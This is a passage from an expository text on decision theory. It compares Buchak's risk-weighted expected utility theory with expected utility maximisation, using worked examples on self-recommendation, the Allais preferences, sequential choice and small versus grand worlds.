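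| | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Rhoda's value | Eulalie's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, act *a* | 3 | 6 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Problem 1, act *b* | 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Problem 2, act *c* | 4 | 19 | 7.75 | 11.5 |
| Problem 2, act *d* | 7 | 9 | 7.5 | 8 |

Rhoda would pick *a* in problem 1 and *c* in problem 2. Before she knows which problem she will face, this pattern of choices gives her an equal chance of 3, 4, 6 or 19, which she values at

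$$3 + (0.75)^2 \times 1 + (0.5)^2 \times 2 + (0.25)^2 \times 13 = 4.875$$

Picking *b* and *d* gives her an equal chance of 2, 7, 8 or 9, which she values at

$$2 + (0.75)^2 \times 5 + (0.5)^2 \times 1 + (0.25)^2 \times 1 = 5.125$$

She would therefore rather have someone pick *b* and *d* for her than make her own choices. The main reason is that the large prize of 19, which made *c* attractive, counts for much less when problem 2 might not arise. In problem 2 on its own, the prize has a weight of r(0.5) = 0.25. When problem 2 is only half likely to arise, that weight falls by more than half, to r(0.25) = 0.0625.

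Eulalie has no such conflict. She values a pattern at the average of her values for its two acts, so picking the better act in each problem always gives her the best pattern. For *b* and *c* the average is 8.25, and no other pattern does better. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) prove this in general for Savage's version of EU theory, in which acts don't affect the state. They also prove that an EU maximizer ranks every other way of choosing strictly below maximizing EU, unless the two differ only in problems she is certain not to face.

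Passing the test doesn't make a theory correct. Pettigrew shows in his 2022 post that Maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is best, is also self-recommending, though it requires choosing £1 for certain over a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p.

The example also gives Rhoda no reason to move towards EU. She values Eulalie's pattern at 4.8125, slightly below her own. By her own valuation, she would do better to copy someone even more cautious, with r(p) = p³, who would pick *a* and *d*, a pattern she values at 5.0625.

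Pettigrew himself thought it unfair to judge REU theory on a single pair of problems. He then considered every problem with two acts, two equally likely states and whole-number utilities from 0 to 22, treating all of them as equally likely to arise. Someone with r(p) = p² would prefer to choose with an exponent of 1.5, someone with 1.5 would prefer 1.4, and so on down to 1.1. In *On choosing how to choose* (2023), he let the utilities take any value between 0 and 1 and set the credence in one state at 0.3. Someone with an exponent of 2 ranked exponents between about 1.2 and 2 above her own, but not EU.

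### From the Allais choices to a general problem

Pettigrew and colleagues show that a similar conflict follows from the Allais preferences themselves. Their argument also works with the prizes in Briggs's lotteries. Suppose a share will yield 2000 utils, or nothing if the company goes bust. Rhoda thinks the company has a 1 in 11 chance of going bust, and she could have a sure 1000 utils instead of the share. She values the share at (10/11)² × 2000, or about 1653 utils, so she would buy it.

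Now suppose she has to leave instructions with a broker. She thinks there is an 11% chance that the choice will come up, and she will get 1000 if it doesn't. Telling the broker to buy amounts to choosing L2, and telling him to take the sure 1000 amounts to L1, which she values 9.9 utils more highly. She will therefore tell him to take the 1000, even though she would buy the share if she faced the choice herself.

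Someone with the Allais preferences can't avoid the conflict by preferring the sure 1000 when the choice comes up. If she will get nothing when the choice doesn't come up, the two instructions amount to L3 and L4, and she will tell the broker to buy the share. If she is indifferent between the share and the sure 1000, adding a small bonus to one of them recreates the conflict.

In these cases REU theory is *strongly self-undermining*, which Pettigrew (2025) defines in *Choosing from a point of view* as ruling out every way of following the theory. In another of his examples, someone will be offered a bet at a price she doesn't yet know. If the bet pays 10 utils and every price from 0 to 10 is equally likely, anyone with a risk function other than r(p) = p would rather leave the decision to someone with a different credence or risk function. If Rhoda is 50% confident of winning, she will buy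 at any price below 2.5. Before she learns the price, she values this policy at about −0.17, which is worse than always refusing.

### Possible defences

A defender could say that REU theory covers only ordinary choices, not choices about how to choose. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its proponents offer it as a general theory, whose verdicts depend only on credences, utilities and attitudes to risk. Rhoda's instructions to the broker have the same possible results, with the same probabilities, as L1 and L2. The defender would need to explain why the formula applies to the lotteries but not to the instructions.

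Rhoda could also make her later choice match her instructions by changing her credences when the choice comes up. To prefer the sure 1000, she would have to lower her confidence that the company will survive from 91% to below about 71%, although the offer gives her no evidence about the company. Some standard arguments against such changes assume EU maximization, so an REU theorist need not accept them. Pettigrew and colleagues still regard accepting such changes as a "significant bullet to bite".

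A defender of REU could reply more modestly that people rarely have exactly the uncertainty these examples require. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore tried 25 distributions over the utilities in two-act, two-state problems, with credences from 0.1 to 0.9 and exponents from 0.5 to 2. In every case with an exponent other than 1, the person preferred some other exponent to her own. They have no general theorem for REU, so a defender can still argue that reasonable uncertainty about future decisions takes some other form.

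It is also debatable how bad self-undermining is. Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. If such a theory were correct, everything it forbids would be irrational, including following the theory itself. But it can't be irrational to follow the correct theory of rationality.

An REU theorist can answer that the theory forbids Rhoda to *instruct* the broker to buy but permits her to buy when the offer comes. These decisions differ because when she writes the instructions, she may still get 1000 without facing the choice, and by the time the offer comes, that possibility is gone. To derive a contradiction, Pettigrew must also assume that individually rational choices together form a rational plan. Buchak's theory gives a reason to deny this, since it holds that the value of part of an act depends on the rest of the act. The assumption is also very close to the independence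 principle, a relative of the sure-thing principle, and Pettigrew and colleagues show that any violation of independence produces a self-undermining case.

Even so, Rhoda's position is uncomfortable. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted, but Rhoda expects no change in her utilities or in her credences about the company. Yet she would give up as much as 9.9 utils to stop herself from buying the share. She can't dismiss this by rejecting the measure, as she could with squared error, because the measure is her own. She could be resolute and refuse the share as planned, but she would then be choosing the act with the lower REU at the time of the offer.

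## What it costs to give up the sure-thing principle

Rhoda's trouble with the broker comes from violating the sure-thing principle. Briggs examines how someone who violates it fares when she makes several choices in a row or tries to break a large decision into smaller ones.

### Three ways to choose over time

A *naive* chooser takes the first step of whatever plan she now likes best, without asking whether she will carry it through. A *sophisticated* chooser works backward from her last choice to predict what she will want later, rules out every plan she would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. A *resolute* chooser settles on a plan and keeps to it, even if she later prefers to depart from it.

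In Briggs's Problem 1, naive Rhoda starts her favourite plan and abandons it partway. She ends up with a dominated plan, because another series of choices would have given her more in every state.

The Allais lotteries show how this can happen. Suppose Rhoda holds L2 and can give up 1 util to exchange it for L1. She values L2 at 990.1, so she makes the exchange and now has a sure 999. If she then learns that one of tickets 1–11 has come up, she can give up another util to switch back. She now values L2 at about 1653, so she switches. Whichever ticket comes up, she has 1 or 2 utils less than if she had kept L2.

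Buchak agrees that naive Rhoda is irrational. What she defends is having preferences that call for sophisticated or resolute choice.

### Refusing free information

Problem 2 is aimed at sophisticated Rhoda. Before choosing between L1 and L2, she can learn whether the winning ticket is among tickets 1–11. The information is free, and she gets a small bonus for accepting it (1 util in the figures here). L1+ and L2+ are L1 and L2 with the bonus added.

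| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Rhoda's value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, take L1 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Refuse, take L2 | 0 | 2000 | 1000 | 990.1 |
| Accept, take L1+ | 1001 | 1001 | 1001 | 1001 |
| Accept, take L2+ | 1 | 2001 | 1001 | 991.1 |

Rhoda likes L1+ best, but she knows she wouldn't stick to it. If she learned that the ticket was among 1–11, she would take L2+, which would then be worth 1 + (10/11)² × 2000, or about 1653.9, while L1+ would be worth only 1001. If she learned that it was among 12–100, her choice would make no difference, because both lotteries would pay 1001. As a sophisticated chooser, Rhoda treats accepting the information as choosing L2+, so she refuses it and takes L1.

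She ends up with 1000 utils when she could have had 1001 in every state. She would refuse any bonus below 9.9 utils for the same reason. Eulalie, by contrast, prefers L2+ both before and after learning about the ticket, so she takes the information and the bonus.

In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak said that sophisticated Rhoda does not choose a dominated option, because L1+ is not available to her. Buchak compares this to buying baseball tickets. Wherever one sits, using a dollar-off coupon is better than paying full price, but someone without a coupon does nothing wrong by paying full price.

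Briggs replies that Rhoda does have the coupon, because she can accept the bonus now and choose L1+ later if she faces that choice. In a passage that Buchak quotes, Briggs argues that this is enough to make the plan available to Rhoda, although she can never choose all of it at once.

### One agent or a series of selves

Buchak replies that the reasons for sophisticated choice are also reasons to reject Briggs's notion of availability. She distinguishes two views of what an agent is.

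On the *time-slice* view, a person is a series of selves, each of which forms its own preferences and makes its own choices. Rhoda can influence her later self much as she can influence other people, by setting up rewards and penalties, removing options, or cultivating a desire to honour past wishes. But she cannot now make the later choice, so it makes sense for her to predict it and work around it. No self ever has L1+ as an option, because the earlier self can only accept or refuse the information, and the later self chooses only if the earlier one has accepted.

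On the *holistic* view, the agent is the person who lasts through both choices. She can choose a whole plan, so L1+ is available to her. She has no reason to treat her own later choice as fixed, so she should choose resolutely. She then accepts the bonus, takes L1+ and loses nothing.

Buchak develops the time-slice view by imagining two players with Rhoda's preferences. The first decides whether to accept the information. If she does, the second receives it and chooses between L1+ and L2+. Both players prefer L1+ to L1, but the second would choose L2+, so the first refuses the information and takes L1.

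Game theorists call such a result suboptimal, but most would not call either player irrational, since each does the best she can given what the other will do. Neither player's act is dominated. Accepting is better for the first player if the second would take L1+, and refusing is better if the second would take L2+. Buchak concludes that if rational norms apply only to a person at a single moment, Rhoda's result is unfortunate but none of her selves has done anything wrong.

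Some philosophers disagree about the two players. Edward McClennen argues that people in such a situation can settle on a pair of acts and each do their part. But this is resolute choice for groups, and the two Rhodas would get L1+ by choosing that way. David Gauthier recommends resolute choice where sophisticated choice would lead to a suboptimal result, and sophisticated choice otherwise. His approach would also give Rhoda L1+.

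But the comparison with two players makes Rhoda's result look more ordinary than it is. People usually get stuck in suboptimal outcomes because they want different things. The two Rhodas have the same utilities and the same risk function, and the only difference is that the second knows more. If they were EU maximizers who started with the same credences, the first would gladly leave the choice to the second. Their conflict comes entirely from how they weigh risk, so Briggs can fairly count it against REU theory even if neither self is to blame.

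Buchak concedes that an REU theorist cannot accept both sophisticated choice and a ban on dominated plans. This doesn't worry her, because she thinks the two fit together badly anyway. An REU theorist can accept sophisticated choice and allow dominated plans, or adopt resolute choice and avoid them. Buchak does not decide between these options, but she says resolute choice may be better if a person's selves have a unity that separate people lack.

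### What counts as Rhoda's ends

Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking which of a person's attitudes define her ends. Suppose these attitudes include her preferences among the gambles still open to her. Then, when Rhoda learns that the ticket is among 1–11, choosing L2+ serves her ends at that moment, and her earlier preference for L1+ no longer matters. Sophisticated choice is rational on this view, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the result.

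Thoma points out that this view makes even simpler rules hard to justify. On this view, someone who wanted certainty for its own sake could rationally choose a sure thing over a gamble that had a better outcome in every state.

If instead only outcomes are ends, getting 1000 when one could have had 1001 in every state is a real failure. But a preference between gambles is then only a means to good outcomes, so Rhoda need not follow her later preference for L2+. Thoma argues that someone like Rhoda can then avoid the loss without adopting preferences that satisfy the sure-thing principle.

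This makes resolute choice the more natural option for Buchak. As Thoma notes, Buchak holds that one act can be rationally preferable to another only if it is better in some state, so she too bases reasons for choice on outcomes. It would be awkward for her to say that it doesn't matter if a plan is worse in every state.

Resolute choice has its own difficulty, because when the time comes, Rhoda must take 1001 instead of a gamble she values at 1653.9. The economist Mark Machina defends this kind of choice by saying that a risk someone has borne remains relevant even if it didn't materialize. On his view, what tickets 12–100 would have paid still matters when Rhoda knows that none of them came up. Thoma finds this implausible. Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of EU theory by showing how violating it can lead to a series of losing trades, and devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute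 choice.

Briggs suggests another way out, which is that Rhoda's risk function might change when she gets new information. Buchak does not answer this suggestion. For Rhoda to prefer L1+ after learning that the ticket is among 1–11, r(10/11) would have to fall from about 0.83 to 0.5 or less. That is a large change. If her risk function kept the form r(p) = pˣ, x would have to rise from 2 to about 7.3, and she would then value a coin flip for 100 utils or nothing at less than 1 util.

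Neither side mentions a further problem. Suppose Rhoda plans to take L4 over L3 and then learns the same fact, that the ticket is among 1–11. To keep to this plan, she needs r(10/11) to be at least 0.5. Her information is the same in both cases, and so are the remaining prizes, apart from the bonus. Her risk function would have to depend on what the ruled-out tickets would have paid as well as on what she had learned.

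### Breaking a decision into parts

Most people cannot consider every possible result of a decision at once, so they divide the decision into parts and value each part separately. A *sub-act* is the part of an act that covers only the states in some event. Its *certainty equivalent* is the sure outcome that could replace it without changing the value of the whole act. Briggs's other criticism is that Rhoda's sub-acts have no fixed certainty equivalents.

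Take L2+ on tickets 1–11. Eulalie always values this sub-act at about 1819.2. Rhoda values it at about 1653.9 once she knows that one of those tickets has come up. Beforehand, its value is the sure amount *x* that would leave L2+ as a whole worth 991.1:

$$x + (0.89)^2(1001 - x) = 991.1$$

This gives about 953.4. Briggs's paper gives different figures, but the ones here follow from the formula. Rhoda changes her mind in Problem 2 because the sure alternative, 1001, lies between the two values. In L4+, where tickets 12–100 pay only the bonus, the same sub-act is worth about 1653.9 even beforehand.

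Buchak sees nothing inconsistent in this, since on her theory only outcomes and whole acts have fixed values. But Briggs's complaint is the practical one that Rhoda will find it harder to make ordinary decisions. Buchak replies that Rhoda can still simplify a decision if she divides it in the right way.

Briggs's example is a frozen yogurt that may be cursed. It may also come with a free topping, which may contain the additive E212. Briggs's description implies a 0.4 chance that the yogurt is cursed, and the following chances and utilities:

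| | Topping with E212 | Topping without E212 | No topping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, whether cursed or not | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Utility if cursed | −50 | −30 | −45 |
| Utility if not cursed | 10 | 30 | 15 |

Eulalie values the cursed yogurt at −43 and the uncursed yogurt at 17. Weighting these by 0.4 and 0.6 gives −7. Not buying has utility 0, so she doesn't buy the yogurt.

Buchak calls an event *contiguous* for an act if no outcome outside the event falls strictly between the event's worst and best outcomes. Every cursed yogurt is worse than every uncursed one, so "cursed" and "not cursed" are both contiguous. Rhoda can value them separately, at −43.8 and 13.8, with weights of 0.64 and 0.36. The whole act is then worth about −23.1, so she doesn't buy the yogurt. If she later decides that an uncursed yogurt without topping is worth 20 instead of 15, the value for "cursed" stays the same.

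The decision-maker can't divide the decision by whether there is a topping, because two of the outcomes with a topping fall between the two without one, which are −45 and 15. Buchak thinks this restriction may be reasonable, since the curse matters much more than the topping.

But Rhoda's value for "cursed" is less useful than Eulalie's. If someone told Rhoda that the yogurt was cursed, its value to her would be −46.2, not −43.8. If the chance of a curse rose from 0.4 to 0.5, the value of "cursed" within the act would fall to about −44.1, even though a curse would be no worse than before. Eulalie can use −43 in all these cases. Buchak's method also doesn't help Rhoda with L2 on tickets 1–11, because the 1000 on the other tickets falls between 0 and 2000.

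### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage called a simplified description of a decision a *small world*, and a description that includes everything the person cares about a *grand world*. An EU maximizer can replace a set of detailed possibilities with a single outcome worth their average and get the same answer.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, show that Rhoda cannot do this with her own values. In their example, she values a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 utils at 5/9. On its own, an equal chance of 0 or 1 is worth 1/4 to her. But if she replaces those two outcomes with a single outcome worth 1/4, the gamble's value falls to 4/9. Because the two outcomes are contiguous, a correct replacement exists, namely 3/8, but Rhoda has to consider the whole gamble to find it.

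This is why REU theory has to be applied to grand-world decisions, in which even L1 is a gamble over how the winner's life will go. To test the Allais preferences in that setting, Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve centred on the prize's utility. In Briggs's units, its standard deviation is 200. Rhoda's values change as follows:

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes as final outcomes | 1000 | 990.1 | 12.1 | 20 |
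| Prizes as gambles over lives | 887 | 900 | −79 | −73 |

Rhoda now prefers L2 to L1 and L4 to L3, as Eulalie does. With r(p) = p², a gamble is worth what you would get on average by playing it twice and keeping the worse result. L1 used to give the same result both times, but now it doesn't, and its value falls by 113 utils. L2 was already risky, and its value falls by only 90.

Making Rhoda more risk-averse doesn't restore the Allais preferences. By the time the exponent in r(p) = pˣ reaches 2.57, she prefers L3 to L4 but still prefers L2 to L1. A standard deviation of 100 would allow the Allais preferences for exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9, but she would then have to be almost certain that life with the prize would turn out better than the life she now expects.

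Buchak responds that the curves should be lopsided, because money makes the worst lives much less likely, and that the largest prize is probably worth only 1.3 times the middle one. With both changes, r(p) = p² again yields the Allais preferences. But making a bell curve lopsided also makes it narrower. Buchak sets the spread at 170 in Briggs's units, but the resulting standard deviation is only about 106, close to the 100 that she concedes is implausibly small.

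Her other response is that people treat the Allais choices as if nothing else were uncertain. REU theory then captures their reasoning, which they misapply if they use it for real money. This preserves the Allais example as an objection to EU theory but leaves open how often REU theory supports the cautious choices people actually make.

The grand-world requirement also weakens Buchak's reply to Briggs about simplification, though neither discusses this. The event "cursed" was contiguous because every cursed yogurt was worse than every uncursed one. If the outcomes are whole lives, it is no longer contiguous, because a good life with a cursed yogurt is better than a bad life with an uncursed one. Rhoda can divide the decision as Buchak suggests only if she leaves out the rest of her life, which REU theory requires her to include.

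Someone with limited time has to leave most of a grand-world decision out of her calculation. Thoma and Weisberg argue that she would then do better to maximize expected utility (EU) than risk-weighted expected utility (REU). A simplified EU calculation gives the same answer as the full one, and Buchak herself says that, on plausible assumptions, EU and REU maximizers choose almost alike in grand-world decisions. The simplified EU calculation will therefore usually come close to what REU theory recommends in the grand world, while a simplified REU calculation may not.
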